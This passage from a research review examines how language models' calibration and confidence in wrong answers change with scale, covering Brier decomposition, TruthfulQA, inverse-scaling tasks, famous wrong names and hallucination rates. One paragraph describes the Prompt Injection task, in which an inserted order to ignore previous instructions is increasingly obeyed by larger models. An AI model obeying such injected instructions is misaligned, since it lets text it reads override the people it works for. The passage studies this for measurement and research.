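Half of the improvement comes from the uncertainty term. The other half comes from the calibration term, even though the model's confidence never changed. Separating the two terms therefore removes accuracy's effect on the uncertainty term but not its effect on the calibration term, so a study also has to report average confidence.

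Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' MMLU results for base models allow part of this calculation. Accuracy gives the uncertainty term, and subtracting the Brier score from it gives the combined effect of calibration and resolution. The last column shows this difference as a percentage of the uncertainty term. The calculation assumes that the letter scores cover only each model's top answer, which is likely but not certain.

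| Base models | Brier score | Uncertainty | Reduction below uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 0.171 to 0.123 | 0.234 to 0.192 | 27% to 36% |
| Qwen3 4B to 30B | 0.171 to 0.114 | 0.219 to 0.151 | 22% to 25% |
| Gemma 3 4B to 27B | 0.197 to 0.142 | 0.250 to 0.197 | 21% to 28% |

The fall in uncertainty accounts for most of the fall in the Brier score for Llama, and for nearly all or more than all of it in the other two families. A lower Brier score in a larger base model is therefore poor evidence of better confidence. The last column rises in all three families, so the larger models' confidence may be more informative relative to what was possible. But each model answered only about 285 questions, and differences this small could be due to chance.

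The P(True) results from the same study avoid this problem because, for every model, one in four proposed answers was correct, which keeps the uncertainty term fixed. The larger model had a lower Brier score in all three families, so the gains must come from calibration, resolution or both. In Llama, calibration clearly contributed, since ECE also fell sharply. This is the best evidence that calibration gains from scale in base models do not always come from answering more questions correctly, although knowing more surely helped the larger model judge the options.

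AUROC also doesn't change merely because a model is right more often. It compares confidence on right answers with confidence on wrong ones, so it stays the same if the distribution of confidence within each group stays the same. In Plaut and colleagues' post-trained models, average AUROC correlated with accuracy at 0.83, and it rose from 0.573 for Llama 2 7B to 0.694 for Llama 2 70B. However, Mixtral 8x7B was more accurate than Llama 3 8B (69.0% against 58.6%) but had a lower AUROC (0.616 against 0.712). Letter probabilities can therefore become more informative with scale, even though stated confidence did not in Shen's Gemma models.

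To settle the question for base models, a study would need to report accuracy, average confidence, AUROC and all three Brier terms for every model size in a family. Most of the studies of model size report only accuracy and ECE. For next-token prediction, the log-loss reductions that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured already give a minimum estimate of calibration error alone.

Researchers could also match accuracy without selecting questions by whether the models answered them correctly. A separate model could grade the questions by difficulty, and the larger base model could then answer a harder set than the smaller one, with the difficulty levels chosen so that the two have equal accuracy. A model that is calibrated at each level of difficulty would keep an ECE of zero in this test.

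A further experiment would show how much of the gain comes from accuracy alone. Researchers would pair the larger model's answers with the smaller model's confidence on the same questions, then measure ECE. If ECE were as low as with the larger model's own confidence, higher accuracy would be enough to explain the improvement. If ECE were higher, the larger model's confidence must have changed in a way that improved calibration.

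## When are larger models more confidently wrong?

Larger models are most likely to be more confidently wrong when something common in their training text, such as a popular myth, competes with the right answer. The evidence is limited, because few studies measured confidence at several sizes and most of those tested old or post-trained models. A larger model can also make more high-confidence errors because it is confident more often, even if it is perfectly calibrated.

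### More confident errors from a calibrated model

Suppose a small model answers 1,000 questions with 50% confidence in each and gets half of them right. It makes 500 errors, none of them confident. A larger model has 95% confidence on 800 of the questions and 50% on the other 200, and its accuracy in each group matches its confidence. It makes 40 errors in the first group and 100 in the second. Total errors fall from 500 to 140, but confident errors rise from zero to 40. The third row of the table shows a model with the same confidence as the larger model that gets only 80% of the first group right.

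| Model | Errors | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong | Average confidence in wrong answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, calibrated | 500 | 0 | no confident answers | 0.50 | 0 |
| Larger, calibrated | 140 | 40 | 5% | 0.63 | 0 |
| Larger, overconfident | 260 | 160 | 20% | 0.78 | 0.12 |

The number of confident errors and the average confidence in wrong answers both rise from the first row to the second, although both models are calibrated, so a rise in either figure doesn't mean that calibration got worse. The share of confident answers that are wrong is a better test. If a model is calibrated, at most 10% of the answers it gives with at least 90% confidence will be wrong, however many such answers there are. The 52-billion-parameter base model that Kadavath and colleagues tested on True or False questions was overconfident near the extremes, so its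 most confident answers were wrong more often than this kind of limit allows.

A calibrated model's confident errors can still do harm. If a hospital asks a doctor to review every answer with confidence below 90%, the doctor sees all 1,000 of the small model's answers and can catch every error. With the larger calibrated model, the doctor sees only 200 answers, and 40 errors go unreviewed.

### Popular myths

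A model trained to predict text learns what people write, whether or not it is true. If the question "What happens if you break a mirror?" is followed by "seven years of bad luck" in 70% of the texts where it appears, a perfect predictor would give that answer a probability of 70%. That probability would be calibrated as a prediction of the text, but far too high as an estimate of whether the answer is true. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, call such answers imitative falsehoods. They expected larger models to produce more of them, because larger models are better at imitating their training text.

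Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They tested several sizes of the base models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J, as well as UnifiedQA. The larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, for example, was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. The best result was from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, which was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant.

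Part of this trend comes from the scoring, which counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, even if the answer is "No comment." When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 described what a mirror is, which was true but didn't answer the question. The largest repeated the superstition about bad luck. Larger models gave more informative answers, so they had more chances to be wrong.

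In a second version of the test, Lin and colleagues calculated how likely a model was to produce each of several true and false answers, without showing it the options. The score was the true answers' share of the total likelihood. If one true answer has a likelihood of 0.02 and two false ones have 0.05 and 0.01, the score is 0.02/0.08, or 0.25. The GPT-Neo/J model with 6 billion parameters scored 12% lower than the one with 125 million, so it gave relatively more probability to false answers. This is good evidence that confidence shifted towards wrong answers, but the study doesn't report calibration error.

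Lin and colleagues' choice of questions could also have exaggerated the trend. To produce 437 of them, they tested drafts on the largest GPT-3 and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which would make that model look worse than it is. But GPT-Neo/J showed the same trend, although it played no part in the selection. Larger models also did better on control questions, made by changing one to three words so that a question became ordinary trivia. The misconceptions therefore seem to have caused most of the problem.

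The trend disappeared when Kadavath and colleagues listed the options with letters in the prompt. The format may explain the difference. Without a list, the model's probabilities reflect which sentence tends to follow the question in ordinary text. A lettered list looks more like an exam, and the answers that follow exam questions in the training text are usually right. But the two studies also tested different models, so testing GPT-Neo/J on the lettered version would show how much of the difference comes from the format.

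The 2021 scores are a poor guide to current models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) notes that in earlier tests on the BIG-bench version of TruthfulQA, performance fell with model size and then rose again. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that post-training with reinforcement learning from human feedback has reversed the tendency of larger models to repeat common misconceptions.

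### Tasks that larger models did worse on

McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest to find other tasks on which performance gets worse with scale, a pattern called inverse scaling. They received 99 submissions and awarded prizes to 11. They tested mostly base models, and training compute ranged from about 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations.

Ten of the winning tasks are scored by accuracy, which usually reveals little about confidence. But on a question with two options, a model's confidence in its answer is at least 0.5, so a model that is right 30% of the time must have an ECE of at least 0.2. Several large base models scored below 50%. One task, NeQA, adds "not" to ordinary questions, so a model must choose whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. Small models guessed roughly at random. Beyond about 10²² operations, many models did worse than chance because they put more probability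 on the wrong answer, "dog". McKenzie and colleagues suggest that these models could answer the original question but not yet the harder version with "not" in it.

Correct examples in the prompt can cause the same kind of error. In the Hindsight Neglect task, the prompt contains ten solved examples about whether someone was right to take a bet. In all ten, good bets win and bad bets lose. The final question describes a bad bet that won. Small models scored near chance, while many models trained with more than about 10²² operations answered according to the outcome and scored below chance.

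Accuracy below 50% proves overconfidence, but accuracy can fall sharply even when a model's probabilities barely change. Another task, Modus Tollens, asks whether a logical conclusion is correct, and the right answer is always "Yes". Accuracy fell from near 100% in small models to near zero in larger ones. Lowering the probability of "Yes" from 0.51 to 0.49 on every question would take accuracy from 100% to zero, but would raise ECE only from 0.49 to 0.51. The published accuracies don't show whether the larger models shifted this little or became nearly certain of the wrong answer.

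Prompt Injection is the only winning task scored directly by probability. The model has to repeat or capitalise sentences without following any instructions in them. The prompt gives several examples, then a sentence such as an order to ignore the previous instructions and list the seven dwarves. The score is the log loss on the correct continuation, which begins by copying that sentence.

Loss on this task first fell with scale and then rose. The smallest models couldn't copy the sentence reliably. By about 10²¹ operations, models had learned to follow the pattern in the examples, and loss was much lower. Beyond that point, loss rose in every model family as models began to obey the inserted command. Performance also improved and later declined across training checkpoints of Anthropic's larger base models, while some smaller models only improved.

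McKenzie and colleagues point out that growing confidence in wrong answers could explain the rise in loss. Average loss can't confirm this, because it doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong tokens. A few extreme cases can also raise it. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 on 90% of questions and 0.0001 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.93 nats, which is worse than the 0.69 nats of a model that always gives the correct token 0.5. Accuracy and confidence in the top token would help to distinguish these explanations.

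Several of the trends reversed in larger models. Wei and colleagues tested PaLM, a family of base models with up to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with over four times as much compute as any model in the original contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, improved throughout on one, and kept getting worse on four, including Prompt Injection.

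Adding one solved example to the prompt made loss on Prompt Injection improve again at the largest model sizes, but the 540-billion-parameter model still did little or no better than the 1-billion-parameter one. McKenzie and colleagues also found that more examples improved the trend on this task. A confident error on an unusual task may therefore mean that the model is performing a different task from the one intended, which an example can correct.

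### Famous names

A model that hasn't learned a fact may answer with a name that was common in its training data. *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six models, all post-trained, with questions about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. The paper measured how well known a person or place was by the number of Wikipedia language editions that had a page about them. It also counted the Wikipedia articles that mentioned both the subject of the question and the model's answer.

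The table shows the median number of language editions for questions that ChatGPT, in its GPT-3.5 version, got wrong.

| Question | Correct answer | ChatGPT's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Director of a film | 21 | 5 |
| Performer of a song | 31.5 | 39 |
| Birthplace of a player | 75 | 186 |

Ni and colleagues report that between 40% and 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were better known than the correct ones. Wrong answers were much better known than the right ones for birthplaces, slightly better known for songs, and more obscure for films. If wrong and right answers were equally well known on average, the figure would be around 50%, so the tendency towards better-known wrong answers is clear only for birthplaces, where ChatGPT was least accurate and often repeated the same few cities.

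Confidence in wrong answers was high, averaging 0.765 across the models and question sets. For questions about films and songs, it was higher when the wrong answer often appeared in the same articles as the subject of the question. Ni and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 to see whether this relationship changes with size. The table shows how strongly confidence in wrong answers correlated with each measure of familiarity, after removing the effects of the other measures.

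| Post-trained model | Shared articles, films | Shared articles, songs | Fame of answer, films | Fame of answer, songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.195 | 0.221 | 0.310 | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.219 | 0.253 | 0.262 | 0.168 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.229 | 0.237 | 0.242 | 0.194 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that larger models don't solve the problem. The correlation with shared articles didn't weaken with size, although the correlation with fame fell somewhat on films. But these are rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the answers, so they would stay the same if a larger model halved its confidence in every wrong answer. The results show that larger models are still more confident in familiar errors than in unfamiliar ones, but they could be less overconfident overall than smaller models.

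Ni and colleagues' confidence measure may also give famous names higher scores. They averaged the probabilities of the tokens in each answer, as Tan and colleagues did in *BaseCal*, so a name scores higher if it is easy to complete once begun. Suppose a model gives "Christopher" a probability of 0.3 as the first word of a director's name. If it then gives "Nolan" a probability of 0.98, the average is 0.64, although the probability of the full name is only 0.29. If the next word is instead an obscure surname with a probability of 0.2, the average is 0.25.

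Familiarity carries information that a model's confidence lacks. Ni and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether an answer was right. Using only the model's confidence, the network cut average ECE from 0.356 to 0.052. Adding familiarity, measured by the number of shared articles, lowered ECE only to 0.050 but raised AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877. Most of the reduction in calibration error therefore came from rescaling the model's confidence, while familiarity helped identify which answers were wrong.

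Since the models' training data aren't public, Wikipedia is only a rough guide to what the data contain, and the study can't show that familiarity causes overconfidence. Researchers could test this better with Pythia, whose training text is public, by counting how often each name appears and comparing confidence in familiar wrong answers across all the model sizes.

### Errors on questions a model can answer

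Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors that a lack of knowledge can't explain. They counted an answer only if it met three conditions:

1. The model consistently gives the right answer to the plain question, both when it picks the likeliest tokens and when it samples at random.
2. It gives a wrong answer when the prompt changes slightly, for example when the question follows a request for help with a school project.
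3. Its certainty in the wrong answer is above a threshold.

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and by how much the meanings of sampled answers varied. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had certainty above the threshold. The models included the base versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2, as well as post-trained versions.

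In base models, an answer that counts as certain may not have a high probability. About 20% of the base Mistral's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the post-trained version's had at least 0.9. Simhi and colleagues' examples have probabilities of 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49 for the three base models, and between 0.89 and 0.99 for the post-trained ones. One of the base models' supposed errors also looks correct. Gemma answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, but the answer key has "biodiversity".

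These errors don't establish that base models are overconfident, either. In one test on TriviaQA, the base Mistral model gave 691 wrong answers and 18,916 right ones. If 20% of the wrong answers, about 138, had a probability above 0.5, and only half of the right answers did, 1.4% of the answers above that level would be wrong. That is far fewer than a calibrated model could get wrong. The test understates the model's error rate, because Simhi and colleagues had selected questions it could answer. But it shows that very few confident answers can be wrong even when a sizeable share of the errors are confident.

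The confident errors seem to be more than random noise. Simhi and colleagues repeated the test with a second introduction, about two students taking an exam, and measured how many confident errors appeared under both. For the base Mistral on TriviaQA, 28% of the confident errors from either prompt appeared under both, compared with 5% for random selections of errors. The model's least certain errors overlapped almost as much, at 23%, so most of this consistency isn't specific to confident errors. The difference was larger in the post-trained version, where 36% of the confident errors and 14% of the least certain ones overlapped.

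The evidence on size comes from one pair of base models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B. The larger model was about as certain of its wrong answers as the smaller one, and in some cases slightly more certain. Simhi and colleagues suggest the problem may grow with size. But a calibrated model's confidence in its wrong answers can rise as it improves, as in the 1,000-question example, so this result doesn't show that the larger Gemma is worse calibrated.

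*Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a broader definition that covers any wrong answer given with unusually high confidence, whether or not the model can answer the question correctly elsewhere. This would include popular myths and famous but wrong names. The paper reports that these high-confidence errors are harder to remove than ordinary ones.

### Guessing instead of declining

A model can also become wrong more often because it stops declining to answer. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied this in models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, as Futurism reports, in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). The larger and more refined versions were more accurate, but a larger share of their responses that weren't right were wrong answers rather than refusals to answer, according to OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined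 to spew nonsense*.

Suppose an older model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, declines 40 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one answers 70 correctly, declines 5 and gets 25 wrong. Of the questions not answered correctly, the share answered wrongly rises from a third (20 of 60) to five-sixths (25 of 30).

The study can't isolate the effect of size on base models, because the newer models had also received more post-training, which can teach a model to attempt every question. It is also weak evidence about calibration, because a model that answers every question may still have low confidence in its guesses. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar failures in models including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they describe the examples as anecdotal, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

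Current models differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions for the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The company's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully correct, which also include partial answers and refusals. The table covers deployed models, not base models, and combines rates from the company's posts of October and November 2026 with the lowest rates listed on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page.

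| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |

Size doesn't determine the rate. LFM3-1.7B has 1.7 billion parameters, yet its rate falls between those of two settings of the same Gemini model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a model with 1 billion parameters as having the lowest rate, 1%, on an older version of the test. A small model can have a low rate if it declines most questions it can't answer, even if it answers very few correctly.

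A model can also have a high hallucination rate while making few errors. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. If that score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is around 57%, because those wrong answers make up 12 of the 21 percentage points it doesn't get right. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Claude Fable 5.2 gives more than six right answers for each wrong one, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.
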